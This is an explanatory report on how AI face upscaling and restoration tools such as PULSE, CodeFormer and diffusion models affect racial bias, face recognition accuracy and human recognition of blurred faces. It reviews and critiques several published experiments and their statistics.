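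Another possible explanation was that PULSE failed to find matches more often for some groups. The researchers tested it on FairFace, a photo collection with roughly equal numbers of faces under seven race labels, running it five times on each of 100 photos per group. PULSE found a match in 79.2% of runs for Black faces, 83.4% for white faces and 90.2% for Latino faces, with the other four groups between 87.0% and 87.4%. White faces had the second lowest rate, so differences in match rates can't explain why PULSE favoured them. A result counted as a match whatever race the new face appeared to be.

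Menon and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN itself was probably the main cause. They cited an analysis by Salminen and colleagues, who had classified 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated as white, 13.8% as Asian, 10.1% as Black and 3.4% as Indian.

The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed. The Verge reported that he got more non-white faces from the same Obama picture by searching the same StyleGAN model in a different way. His result shows that StyleGAN could produce such faces, but not how often a search would find them. Klingemann warned against judging an algorithm from a few samples.

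### LeCun and Gebru

The best-known argument began on 21 June, when Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He blamed StyleGAN's mostly white training photos, and predicted that the same system trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI fairness researcher, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She said that researchers from marginalised groups had explained this many times, and asked him to listen to them.

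The Gradient collected the tweets that followed. LeCun answered with a thread of 17 tweets. He said he had never claimed that data was the only cause of bias, and listed others, including the model's design, its training objective and how people deploy it. He maintained that PULSE's bias clearly came from the data. He ended by asking for a rational, unemotional discussion, and Gebru withdrew from the exchange. His critics said he had lectured a Black woman on her own subject and then criticised her tone. His defenders said he had argued politely and in good faith, and that people were misrepresenting him.

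LeCun had also written that bias matters far more in a deployed product than in an academic paper. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, objected that research sets the norms for the products built on it. LeCun told The Verge that he had never denied this.

Gebru's point extended beyond PULSE to who builds such systems and whom they harm. But an experiment can test LeCun's claim about PULSE.

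### Testing the photos and the search

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues ran an experiment similar to LeCun's Senegal one, but with cats and dogs, whose labels are less disputed than race. They trained StyleGAN2 on images that were 80% dogs and 20% cats, shrank test photos to 8×8 pixels and had PULSE enlarge them. It turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs, but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. When they trained the generator on 80% cats, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and only 1 of 500 cats into a dog. So LeCun was right that the skew follows the training data, but PULSE also exaggerated it, returning hardly any cats when 20% of the training images were cats.

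Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a blurred photo looks like a cat, but cats are only twice as likely as dogs to produce such a photo. With 80% dogs, the probability that it shows a dog is

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A program that always picks the more likely animal will return a dog, even for the most catlike photo. This is also why choosing the most likely value in the mole example removed every mole. PULSE doesn't calculate these probabilities, but in this experiment it behaved much like a program that does.

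Jalal and colleagues recommend *posterior sampling*, the random draw weighted by probability from the mole example. They approximate it with a step-by-step process that starts from noise, much like diffusion. For the generator trained on 80% dogs, the errors on 8×8 photos were:

| Method | Cats returned as dogs (of 125) | Dogs returned as cats (of 500) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 101 | 10 | 111 |
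| Posterior sampling | 70 | 59 | 129 |

Both methods used the same type of generator and the same training photos, so the difference comes from how they choose a picture. This is good evidence that data alone doesn't explain the skew. However, sampling made more errors in total, so a developer who judged the two methods by overall accuracy would have chosen PULSE.

Sampling also equalizes only the number of errors, not the error rate. Over half the cats came back as dogs, but only about an eighth of the dogs came back as cats. In the extreme case, a photo shrunk to a single pixel shows almost nothing about the animal. Sampling should then return a cat 20% of the time, getting about 100 of the 125 cats and 100 of the 500 dogs wrong. Jalal and colleagues counted 102 errors on cats and 106 on dogs.

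They prove that this problem has no complete solution. If one group is a majority and the photos can't fully distinguish it from the others, no method can both give every group the same error rate and return the groups in their true proportions. Developers can equalise the error rates by giving smaller groups more weight, but they must first decide what the groups are. A method with equal error rates for white and Asian people can't also have equal rates for white, South Asian and East Asian people, unless it never confuses the two Asian groups.

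The team also enlarged the Obama picture with both methods and reported that sampling preserved the features better. That comparison is weaker because the two methods used different face generators.

### What balanced photos change

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues tested the data explanation on human faces in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024). They trained each of five methods twice, once on FairFace and once on a subset of it in which more than 80% of the faces were white. They then enlarged 1,400 test faces, 200 for each of seven race labels, from 16×16 to 128×128 pixels, and used a classifier to check whether the label had changed.

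| Method | Label changed, mostly white training photos | Label changed, balanced training photos |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp, which converts the photo directly into StyleGAN's input | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp, a version of pSp designed to reduce bias | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM, a diffusion model | 68% | 36% |

Balanced photos nearly halved DDRM's error rate but hardly changed PULSE's. They did spread PULSE's output more evenly across the seven labels, reducing the researchers' measure of imbalance by about three quarters. Posterior sampling did well with either set of photos, though its pictures were often blurry.

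Part of the improvement may come from having more photos, since the balanced collection had about 87,000 and the skewed one about 20,000. The figures also depend on the classifier, which is right only about 71% of the time on FairFace. Laszkiewicz and colleagues used only test photos that it had labelled correctly, but it could still mislabel the enlarged faces.

The researchers also averaged all the test faces in each of seven racial groups and shrank the results to 4×4 pixels, which left almost no information about race. They enlarged each picture 100 times. After training on mostly white faces, PULSE returned almost only white faces. After balanced training, it returned no white faces, and nearly all its faces were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino. Balanced training had changed which groups PULSE heavily favoured but had not removed the bias. Even with balanced training photos, none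 of the five methods passed the researchers' statistical tests for equal treatment.

### Why the developers missed it

Menon and colleagues had tested PULSE on CelebA HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, almost 90% of them of white people. Damian told The Register that they would have spotted the problem with a more varied collection. The developers used CelebA HQ only for testing, so it can't have made PULSE produce white faces, but it helps explain why nobody noticed the problem. A program that scored 4 out of 5 on the white faces and 1 on all the others would average 3.7, higher than PULSE's actual score. Janelle Shane similarly writes in AI Weirdness' *Depixellation?* that a program could do terribly on other faces and still rank as the best available.

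Other critics blamed the field's habits. Raji called the failure to test on people of colour astounding. TWIML's *Bias in AI* argues that a developer who doesn't guard against skewed data has made a design decision, even without realising it. The developers' account partly supports this. They were undergraduates who chose StyleGAN for its quality and CelebA because other researchers used it.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a doctoral student in AI, told Vice that research teams needed to be more diverse, because an all-white, all-male team would be unlikely to think about bias in its data or methods. That may often be true, but Menon's presence on the team didn't prevent the problem with PULSE. Testing on a varied set of photos would have been a more reliable safeguard.

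### A fairer method can still show the wrong person

The face in the Obama picture has the wrong apparent race, and it isn't Obama's. Balanced data and sampling can reduce the first fault but do much less about the second. In the earlier robbery example, a fair random draw would still pick the wrong man 63 times out of 64.

The experiments support this. In Laszkiewicz and colleagues' tests, PULSE's faces differed from the true ones by an average of 0.24 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, with either set of training photos. Jalal and colleagues used posterior sampling to reconstruct 500 portraits shrunk by a factor of 32. The method removed glasses from 10 of the 79 adults who wore them and added glasses to 8 of the 301 who didn't. These errors were nearly balanced, as the theory predicts, but they could still mislead a witness looking for a man with glasses.

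Jalal and colleagues suggest that users who don't like a result can run the program again until they get one that represents them. That works for someone restoring a photo of themselves, because they know what they look like. An investigator trying to identify a suspect doesn't know which face is right, and could choose one that fits an existing suspicion.

The PULSE model card describes this fault clearly. It calls the program an art project, unsuitable for identification, that makes "imaginary faces of people who do not exist". It also says PULSE demonstrates that face recognition is impossible from blurry images. That goes too far, because someone choosing among a few known people may need much less detail. Ness told Vice that the pixelated Obama was clearly recognisable, so for anyone who knew Obama's face, the enlargement had made a usable picture worse.

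### What the viral pictures can establish

When shrunk, the faces Shane got from PULSE looked very much like the input, but they obviously showed different people, so a face that matches the blurry photo may still be the wrong person's. She also gave PULSE a picture of a toy giraffe and got a human face, so a convincing portrait doesn't show that there was a person in the photo.

The examples can't show how often PULSE fails, because people share surprising results and rarely post ordinary ones. If 10,000 people had tried the demo and it had changed the person's apparent race in only 1% of cases, they would still have had 100 striking pictures to post. The tests by Ness and Menon make a rate that low unlikely, but they covered only a few faces, which weren't chosen at random.

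Menon and colleagues' success rates for PULSE count any face that matches the photo, so they don't measure its errors. Laszkiewicz and colleagues did measure error rates, of 65% and 59%, but for retrained versions of PULSE that produced smaller portraits. They had to retrain because models trained on the usual portrait collections worked badly on FairFace, where camera angles and cropping vary more. Surveillance stills vary even more, so the error rate for a real suspect photo could be quite different.

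## Tests with face recognition software

With face recognition software, researchers can run the identity check that PULSE's developers left out, and they can run it on thousands of photos.

In *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement* (2024), Norman and Farid asked whether AI enhancement could repair poor photos while preserving the person's identity. Untargeted enhancement did little to improve recognition. In their 2025 paper on head poses, they summarise the earlier finding that better-looking pictures did not reliably improve recognition, and that the tools could add artefacts, some invisible to people, that harmed it. Other teams have since reported results ranging from clear losses to very large gains.

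### Lineups of lookalikes

The 2025 paper uses a test from *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023) that is modelled on the lineups police show to eyewitnesses. The software compares one photo with six others. One of the six is another photo of the same person, and the other five show different people whose faces the software rates as most similar. The software succeeds if it gives the right person the highest score. A random guess would be right one time in six, or 16.7%.

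On real photos, ArcFace succeeded in 82.7% of these lineups and an older program, FaceNet, in 73.1%. Earlier studies had reported 95% to 99% for both on standard tests. The choice of strangers can make that much difference. On a set of computer-generated faces, FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 94.9% when Norman and colleagues replaced the five closest lookalikes with less similar people.

For the 2025 paper, Norman and Farid ran the test on 491,414 photos of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. Recognition programs do worst on faces turned away from the camera, so the researchers tried two programs that redraw a face as if seen from the front. NextFace builds a 3D model of the head from one photo. CFR-GAN draws the frontal face directly and fills in hidden parts. Both left artefacts, so they also ran CodeFormer on the results, with its fidelity setting at 0.7.

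| Treatment of the lineup photos | ArcFace correct | FaceNet correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |

NextFace sometimes warped the face, and it lowered FaceNet's accuracy to near chance. CFR-GAN smoothed away skin texture. CodeFormer repaired some of the damage in three of the four cases, but it lowered ArcFace's accuracy on photos already processed with CFR-GAN. The unprocessed photos gave the best results throughout.

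These totals combine the lineups that restoration corrected with those it made wrong. CFR-GAN followed by CodeFormer corrected 9,749 of the 30,535 lineups that ArcFace had got wrong (31.9%), and 42.1% of those that FaceNet had got wrong. Restoring only the lineups that would otherwise fail would raise accuracy to 92.8% for ArcFace and 84.4% for FaceNet, but that would require knowing in advance which ones they were.

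Investigators don't know this in advance, so Norman and Farid trained another program to predict failures from 810 measurements of a photo, including its sharpness, its lighting and the angle of the head. It caught 51.8% of the failures, and 91.6% of its warnings were right. The researchers credit the 92.8% for ArcFace to this predictor, but that figure is what perfect foresight would give:

89.5 + 0.319 × 10.5 ≈ 92.8

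The measured gain with the predictor was much smaller. Restoring the 3,470 lineups it flagged turned 221 failures into successes and 31 successes into failures, a net gain of 190. The evaluation set apparently contained 48,965 lineups, so accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points.

Norman and Farid also write that restoration made 60% of ArcFace's previously successful lineups fail. If so, ArcFace would have scored about 39% with every lineup restored, but it scored 77.8%, which implies that about 17% of the successes failed. For FaceNet, they report that 21.5% failed, which is consistent with its score of 68.7%.

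Norman and Farid restored the six lineup photos but not the photo they compared them with, whereas police would enhance one poor photo and search it against untouched licence photos. Restoring the strangers' faces too may have made them more alike, so the losses could be smaller in a real search. The researchers also caution that celebrity pictures from the web lack the motion blur, heavy compression and noise of surveillance video.

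### Photos damaged on purpose

The strongest result in favour of enhancement comes from *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025), in which recognition rose from 29.1% to 84.5%. Dubai Police funded the study, and three of the five researchers work in its forensic department.

Researchers took photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection widely used for testing face recognition, and damaged each one in seven ways. They then repaired the photos with Flux.1 Kontext, a general image-editing model based on diffusion, and an add-on for faces. Their prompt asked for a sharp, professional portrait that preserved the person's identity. They used ArcFace, a face recognition model, to compare each picture with a different, undamaged photo of the same person.

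| Damage | Recognised before enhancement | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Shifted colours | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| Simulated photo of a screen | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| Motion blur | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| Black and white speckles | 9.5% | 81.0% |
| Gaussian blur, similar to poor focus | 4.8% | 90.5% |
| Repeated JPEG compression | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging | 0.0% | 71.4% |

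Ugail and colleagues state that they tested 3,000 people, using two photos of each, but LFW is usually said to include only 1,680 people with two or more photos. The percentages also cast doubt on the number tested, because all sixteen are whole numbers of 21sts. For example, 4.8% is 1/21, 52.4% is 11/21 and 85.7% is 18/21. With 3,000 people in each row, that would be an extraordinary coincidence. The table more likely shows 21 comparisons per row, or 168 altogether. The figures before enhancement also average 31.0%, not the 29.1% the researchers report.

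With 168 comparisons, the margin of error on the overall gain would be 7 or 8 percentage points either way, not the 1.3 that Ugail and colleagues give. It would be wider for a single row. For example, the 15 successes out of 21 with the shrunken photos are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 86%. But chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 1 in 21 to 19 in 21. If the table is accurate, enhancement greatly helped ArcFace with these pictures.

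That doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because ArcFace made poor use of the information in the damaged photos. Gaussian blur on its own only averages neighbouring pixels, and software can undo much of it if there is little noise. Surveillance footage often has blur, noise and compression together, which leaves less to recover. Ugail and colleagues acknowledge that real forensic pictures combine several kinds of damage that interact unpredictably, while most of their tests applied one kind at a time.

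Ugail and colleagues also used a puzzling threshold, counting a match when the cosine similarity reached "75%". In Cooper and Farid's tests, ordinary photos of the same person had an average ArcFace score of 0.71, so a threshold of 0.75 would have rejected about two-thirds of them. Yet Ugail and colleagues report that every undamaged pair matched. They may have rescaled the scores, for instance so that a cosine of 0.5 became 75%. Even 0.5 is stricter than the 0.42 that Cooper and Farid set for one false match in a million. With a threshold that strict, many damaged photos would fail to match before enhancement, leaving a lot of room for enhancement to raise the match rate.

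Ugail and colleagues don't give a false match rate, but they report that precision, the share of declared matches that were correct, rose from 0.876 to 0.981. This is encouraging, but precision depends on how many pairs of strangers the test included, which they don't report. If there was one pair of strangers for every genuine pair, a precision of 0.981 would mean a false match rate of about 1.6%, and a search of a million faces would return around 16,000 strangers.

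Another test with artificial blur suggested the opposite. Yang, Li and Zeng (2024), in *The Effects of AI-Driven Face Restoration on Forensic Face Recognition*, blurred portraits of 50 men and 50 women at two strengths and restored them with four tools, including the commercial programs HitPaw Photo Enhancer and Topaz Photo AI. Three commercial recognition systems, from Baidu, Ali Cloud and ArcSoft, then scored each picture's similarity to the original on a scale of 0 to 100.

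| Picture compared with the original | Baidu, average score | Ali Cloud, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately blurred | 98.4 | 96.3 |
| The same, restored (range over four tools) | 96.4–97.4 | 92.3–94.6 |
| Heavily blurred | 95.3 | 89.8 |
| The same, restored (range over four tools) | 83.4–89.1 | 82.4–86.2 |

Yang, Li and Zeng conclude that restoration brought no significant improvement, but this understates their results. Every tool lowered the average score at both strengths of blur, and they report similar results for ArcSoft. Restoration also made the scores less consistent. For heavily blurred faces, the standard deviation of Baidu's scores rose from 1.4 to between 6.0 and 7.3, so some faces lost much more than the average.

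This design favours the blurred photos. The researchers compared each one with the photo they had made it from, so the two shared head position, lighting and expression. A police search would compare it with a photo from another day. The blurred photos' scores were also so high to start with that restoration could hardly raise them. And since the test included no photos of other people and no second photos of the same person, it can't show whether a search would have found the right person.

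### Surveillance footage and combined frames

Forensic examiners can express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio (LR). This is the probability of getting a particular similarity score if two pictures show the same person, divided by the probability of getting it if they show different people. With an LR of 100, the score is 100 times more probable for the same person. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (2024) tested such ratios with ArcFace, FaceNet and a third program, QMagFace, on five collections of faces. The researchers judged the ratios by their log-likelihood-ratio cost:

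Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-person pairs]

A perfect system scores 0, and a system that gives every pair an LR of 1, and so provides no information, scores 1. The formula severely penalises confident mistakes. For example, if two strangers get an LR of 1,000, their term in the second average is almost 10.

Enhancing the images with CodeFormer before comparison made the results worse, which the researchers had not expected, and they advise against using it for this kind of evidence. The two best methods used only what the camera recorded. The best was choosing the clearest frames and those that most resembled the reference photo in attributes such as pose, followed by combining frames with more weight on the better ones.

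dos Santos and colleagues report much better results for their multi-frame diffusion model. They searched each restored face against a set of known people and counted how often the right person came first. The celebrity test used 500 people and faces shrunk to 16×16 pixels. The surveillance test used 90 people, with five poor pictures of each.

| Picture used for the search | Right person first, celebrities | Right person first, surveillance |
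|---|---|---|
| Low-resolution photo | 11.8% | 31.1% |
| Restored with GFP-GAN | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| Restored with SDE-SR, a diffusion model using one photo | 45.6% | 47.1% |
| Restored with dos Santos and colleagues' model, using several photos | 59.6% | 52.2% |

Most of the improvement was possible with a single photo. Using just one, SDE-SR, an earlier model from the same group, achieved about 70% of the gain in the celebrity test and 76% in the surveillance test. The additional photos helped more in the celebrity test, where there were more than eight per person on average and the faces were less noisy.

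The same recognition program, AdaFace, computed the combined face measurements that guide the restoration and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned to draw faces that suit AdaFace. Restoration might help other programs less. The researchers compare their restored faces with a single low-resolution photo, which is a weak baseline because an investigator could search with the combined measurements directly, without making a picture. Since restoration adds no information about the person, a direct search might do just as well.

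Even the best model put the wrong person first in 40% of the celebrity searches and 48% of the surveillance searches. The searches used small collections that always included the right person. A police database may hold tens of millions of faces, with far more lookalikes, and the person in the footage may not be in it.

Hwang, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification*, enlarged faces from 32×32 to 256×256 pixels and measured the effect of adding a second frame. Their model's output had an average ArcFace similarity to the sharp original of 0.674 with one frame and 0.792 with two. Using more frames doesn't guarantee a better score, though. Two rival programs that also combine frames scored 0.637 and 0.659, below the 0.685 of VQFR, a face restorer that uses only one.

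Hwang and colleagues used ArcFace both to train the model and to score it, so their figures need the same caution as those for AdaFace. They also compared each restored frame with a sharp version of the same frame, not with a separate photo of the person. They tested how well their method could find people across cameras, but they used pictures of whole bodies, where clothing helps, so we can learn little from the test about searching for a face. Their method put the right person first in 90.3% of cases, against 89.1% for the best rival.

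### Filling in a masked face

Cooper and Farid began their study of mask removal after an AI-generated face led people to misidentify a masked immigration agent in Minneapolis. Besides the test with masked senators, they ran one with 400 faces, split equally between men and women and across four racial groups. They cut away everything below the bridge of the nose and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to complete each face.

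The completed faces had an average ArcFace similarity to the originals of 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini. Grok completed only 80 of the faces, because the researchers had to use its website. Photos of different people average only 0.04, so the upper half of a face gives the software considerable information. But the completed picture is a much poorer match than a second ordinary photo of the same person, which scores 0.71. The scores for completed faces are probably inflated, because the pictures kept the lighting and head position of the originals. Compared with the senators' official portraits, which were taken on other occasions, the completed faces averaged 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini.

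The two programs often did well on different senators, and one program's scores explained only 18% of the variation in the other's (r² = 0.18). In the test with 400 faces, both scored lower on women than on men. ChatGPT did better on South Asian faces than on those of other groups, and Gemini did worse on East Asian faces.

The senators' results can be applied to a search of a million people that includes the suspect. Suppose the operator sets the threshold for a false match rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The search will return about

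1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

strangers, and it will miss the suspect 28.6% of the time. With an ordinary photo it would also return about 100 strangers, but would miss the suspect only about once in a million searches. Other thresholds exchange one kind of error for the other:

| False match rate | Strangers returned from a million faces | Suspect missed, AI-unmasked photo |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8.1% |
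| 0.1% | 1,000 | 17.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 28.6% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 40.7% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 52.3% |

Many police systems return a list of fixed length instead of everyone above a threshold. A list of 243 candidates, the length used in the Williams case, would correspond to a false match rate of about 0.024%. The list would omit the suspect in 17% to 29% of searches, and an analyst would have more than 240 strangers to rule out. The choice of recognition program matters less. With AdaFace instead of ArcFace, the share of missed suspects ranged from 6.3% to 44.5% over the same false match rates.

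The number of strangers the search returns is less certain than the share of suspects it misses, because the thresholds come from ordinary photos. A face completed by AI may match more strangers than a real face, since generative models tend to produce typical features. If its average similarity to strangers were 0.12 instead of 0.04, with the same spread, the threshold in the worked example would let through about 0.33% of strangers, and the search would return about 3,300 instead of 100.

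The strictest thresholds are also extrapolations. Four hundred faces, divided evenly by gender and race, give at most 9,800 pairs of strangers within the same group. This is too few to measure an error rate of one in a million, so Cooper and Farid fitted a bell curve to the scores and calculated the threshold from its tail. If real scores have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, the false match rate will be higher than calculated.

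Cooper and Farid don't report how the masked photos would have scored without any editing. Some recognition programs can handle masks, and police could search a masked photo as it is. The results show that AI-unmasked faces make poor probe images, but they don't show whether unmasking is better or worse than leaving the mask on. The error rates could also be higher for ordinary people, because the image models may have been trained on many photos of these senators.

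### Why the results conflict

Much depends on how well the software did before enhancement. Suppose it identifies a share *a* of people correctly without restoration. If restoration rescues a share *r* of the failures and spoils a share *b* of the successes, then restoring every picture helps only when

(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *b*, or *a* < *r* / (*r* + *b*)

For FaceNet, Norman and Farid found *r* = 0.421 and *b* = 0.215, which puts the break-even point at 66%. For ArcFace, *r* = 0.319 and the implied *b* of about 0.17 also give roughly 66%. Both programs were already above that level, at 73.0% and 89.5%, so restoring every photo made their results worse. Ugail and colleagues started lower, at 29.1%, as did dos Santos and colleagues, at 11.8% and 31.1%, so restoration had many more failures to rescue than successes to spoil. These results support enhancing only photos that the software can't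 otherwise read, although the break-even point will differ for other tools and photos.

Low initial accuracy does not guarantee that restoration will help, however. GFP-GAN raised the share of correct first candidates from 11.8% to 19.8% in the celebrity test but lowered it from 31.1% to 17.8% in the surveillance test. Both tests used the same restoration program, recognition program and research team, so the difference must come from the pictures. The celebrity photos were sharp photos that the researchers had shrunk, while the surveillance pictures also had real noise, difficult lighting and turned heads. Restoration models tend to do better on test photos damaged in much the same way as their training photos than on real footage.

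The threshold can change the measured gain from enhancement even when the pictures are identical. In a hypothetical test, enhancement raises the average similarity between photos of the same person from 0.30 to 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.35, the share of people recognised would rise from 31% to 69%, but at 0.50 it would rise only from 2% to 16%. A study could correctly report either result. Tests that rank candidates avoid this problem, but their results depend on how many lookalikes the researchers include.

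Some tests measure only how often the right person matches. A tool can do well on these by raising all similarity scores, including those between strangers. The US standards agency NIST (2026) warns that an enhanced photo may bring the right person into the candidate list but may also produce a false match. Dos Santos and colleagues also report the AUC, which takes strangers into account. It is the probability that a random pair of photos of the same person scores higher than a random pair of photos of different people. In the celebrity test, the right person ranked first more often with GFP-GAN than with the unrestored photos, but the AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.865.

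Their own model improved both measures, raising the AUC to 0.951 for celebrities and from 0.815 to 0.918 for surveillance pictures. That is better evidence than a higher match rate alone, because the model also separated the right people from strangers more clearly. But the AUC averages over all thresholds, while a search of millions of faces depends on the few strangers with the highest scores. A test with 90 or 500 people includes hardly any such strangers.

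## Tests with human viewers

People don't compute similarity scores, so ArcFace's results may not show whether a picture would help a witness. Velan and colleagues knew of no earlier study of whether modern super-resolution helps people recognise faces, so they ran one in 2022. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with newer models since.

### Thirty famous faces

Velan and colleagues downloaded sharp, frontal portraits of 30 actors, politicians and musicians. They shrank 14 of them to 20×20 pixels and 16 to 32×32, then enlarged each one eightfold, once with bicubic interpolation and once with a trained model. They used SRFlow for the smaller faces and GLEAN for the larger ones because each model accepts only one input size. Like GFP-GAN, GLEAN takes facial detail from a generative model already trained to produce portraits. SRFlow learns the range of sharp faces that could correspond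 to a small one and picks from it.

The researchers received 135 responses to an untimed online form that asked people to type each celebrity's name or leave the answer blank. Each person saw 15 faces enlarged by interpolation and 15 by AI, and a second version of the form swapped the two sets. Nine people recognised fewer than half the faces, mostly leaving blanks or giving joke answers. Excluding them left 96 people for one version and 30 for the other.

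The *gain* for each face is the share of people who recognised the AI version minus the share who recognised the interpolated one. The average gain was −0.0093, so AI made recognition worse by slightly less than one percentage point. Median accuracy was also higher with interpolation at both sizes, although the AI pictures looked much better. Results for single faces varied widely:

| Celebrity | Width of the small picture | Gain from AI | What the researchers saw in the AI version |
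|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Willis | 20 pixels | +0.32 | A good likeness, apart from the mouth |
| Tommy Lee Jones | 32 pixels | −0.14 | A convincing face, but with differently shaped eyes and mouth |
| Morgan Freeman | 32 pixels | −0.20 | Artefacts |
| Hillary Clinton | 20 pixels | −0.25 | Artefacts and a younger look |

The gains for single faces are unreliable because the groups were so uneven. For a face that half the viewers recognise, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 0.2 about one time in twenty. Each gain also compares one group with the other, and the two may have differed in skill. Over all 30 faces, differences in skill largely cancel because each group saw equal numbers of AI and interpolated faces. The average is more reliable, though chance could still obscure a true gain or loss of three or four percentage points.

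Velan and colleagues give the gains a standard deviation of 0.46, which is too high if every gain lay between −0.25 and +0.32, since the maximum would then be about 0.29. The researchers weighted the figures by group size, which may have inflated the standard deviation and affected the average too.

### Smoothing away what people recognise

Velan and colleagues suggest that the models "normalise" faces, which makes them harder to recognise because people rely on peculiarities such as scars and moles. They write on their company's blog that the networks sometimes replaced peculiar traits with "more standard" ones, as with the lost moles in the earlier example. The researchers compare this to a 2010 experiment by Ueda and Koyama, in which light make-up slightly helped people recognise faces and heavy make-up made it harder. They also point out that trained models clearly help with blurred number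 plates, where the characters are standard by design.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers examined individual pictures only after they knew which ones had done badly, and they didn't measure how typical each AI face was. They also suggest that viewers' own visual systems may make up for what interpolation leaves out. Someone who knows Bruce Willis's face has a better idea of what it looks like than a model trained on thousands of other people. An Australian National University project, *Improving human perception of low resolution face images*, set out to test the opposite of smoothing, which is to caricature a blurred face by exaggerating its structure.

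The test has other limits. The small pictures came from clean portraits that lacked the noise and compression of real footage, and both models are now several years old. The researchers scored a wrong name the same as a blank, but in a police inquiry a wrong name can lead officers to an innocent person. Three of the four researchers worked for Amped Software, whose products then included no AI super-resolution, so the result suited their employer.

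### Knowing a face and matching a stranger's

Anyone who named Bruce Willis already knew his face. Comparing two photos of a stranger is much harder. *Face matching and metacognition* explains that viewers have no experience of how an unfamiliar face varies, so they have to rely on the visual properties of the particular pictures. A difference in lighting can then make two photos of the same person look like photos of different people.

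In *The effect of image pixelation on unfamiliar face matching*, Bindemann, Attard and colleagues (2013) cite an experiment in which people could still identify about half of a set of famous faces only 10 pixels wide. For their own experiment, they asked 20 students whether pairs of photos showed the same stranger. When both photos were sharp, the students correctly judged about 90% of the same-person pairs. This fell to 66% when one photo had only 20 pixels across the face, and to 48%, no better than guessing, at 8 pixels. For pairs of different people, accuracy fell from 85% to around 60% at all three levels of pixelation tested. The two photos of each person were taken minutes apart in the same lighting, so real cases are likely to be harder.

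A public appeal relies mainly on people who know the suspect, such as friends or colleagues, who may need very little detail to recognize the face. Detectives working through a candidate list and members of the public comparing the picture with strangers' photos online have the harder task of matching an unfamiliar face.

The celebrity test is therefore closer to a public appeal than to an examiner's work, and it gives no reason to expect more correct names from an AI-upscaled version. But the test probably made recognition easier than an appeal does, because respondents would soon have noticed that every face was famous, while someone who sees a police appeal online has no reason to expect a colleague's face.

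Bindemann and colleagues also found that displaying both pictures at a quarter of their original size helped viewers match strangers' faces. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points for same-person pairs and 12 for different-person pairs. Reducing the pictures to an eighth brought no further improvement. Pixelation adds hard edges between blocks that don't belong to the face, and these are less distracting in a smaller picture. Blurring has a similar effect. This may help explain why interpolation, which softens the blocks, did so well against AI in the celebrity test.

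### How accuracy falls with resolution

For *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino and colleagues showed 320 pairs of police mugshots to 100 untrained university students and employees. One photo in each pair was sharp. The researchers shrank the other until 5 to 30 pixels separated the pupils, then enlarged it with bicubic interpolation, which does not use AI. Participants had 15 seconds to judge whether both photos showed the same person, answering "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes".

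The face widths in the table are estimates from average proportions. The certainty score gives full credit for a plain "yes" or "no", half for "probably" and none for "unsure".

| Pixels between the pupils | Pixels across the face | Correct, all pairs | Correct, same person | Correct, different people | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 76 | 66.2% | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 51 | 63.5% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% |
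| 15 | 38 | 58.3% | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 25 | 50.7% | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 13 | 35.9% | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% |

The average face in the QMUL-SurvFace surveillance collection, 20 pixels wide, falls between the last two rows.

Even the best result is poor, partly because Merino and colleagues chose difficult pairs. They used ArcFace to find different people who looked alike and photos of the same person that looked different, to imitate what an examiner sees in a candidate list. They also cite the Kent Face Matching Test, in which untrained people were right only 66% of the time with good-quality photos. Much of the error at 30 pixels may therefore come from the difficulty of matching unfamiliar faces at any resolution.

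Merino and colleagues describe the 35.9% at 5 pixels as below chance. But "unsure" was an allowed answer and apparently counted as wrong, so a person who was merely guessing could score below 50%. A certainty score of 70.7% means that at most 29.3% of the answers were "unsure". If we leave those out, the share of correct answers is at most

35.9 / 70.7 ≈ 51%

At this resolution, then, people who gave a definite answer did no better than a coin toss.

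At 10 pixels, ArcFace judged 95.3% of the same pairs correctly, while people judged 50.7% correctly. The pictures still contained enough information to separate most of the pairs, but people couldn't use it. Better processing could therefore help human viewers in principle. At 5 pixels, ArcFace did worse than people, judging 26.6% correctly.

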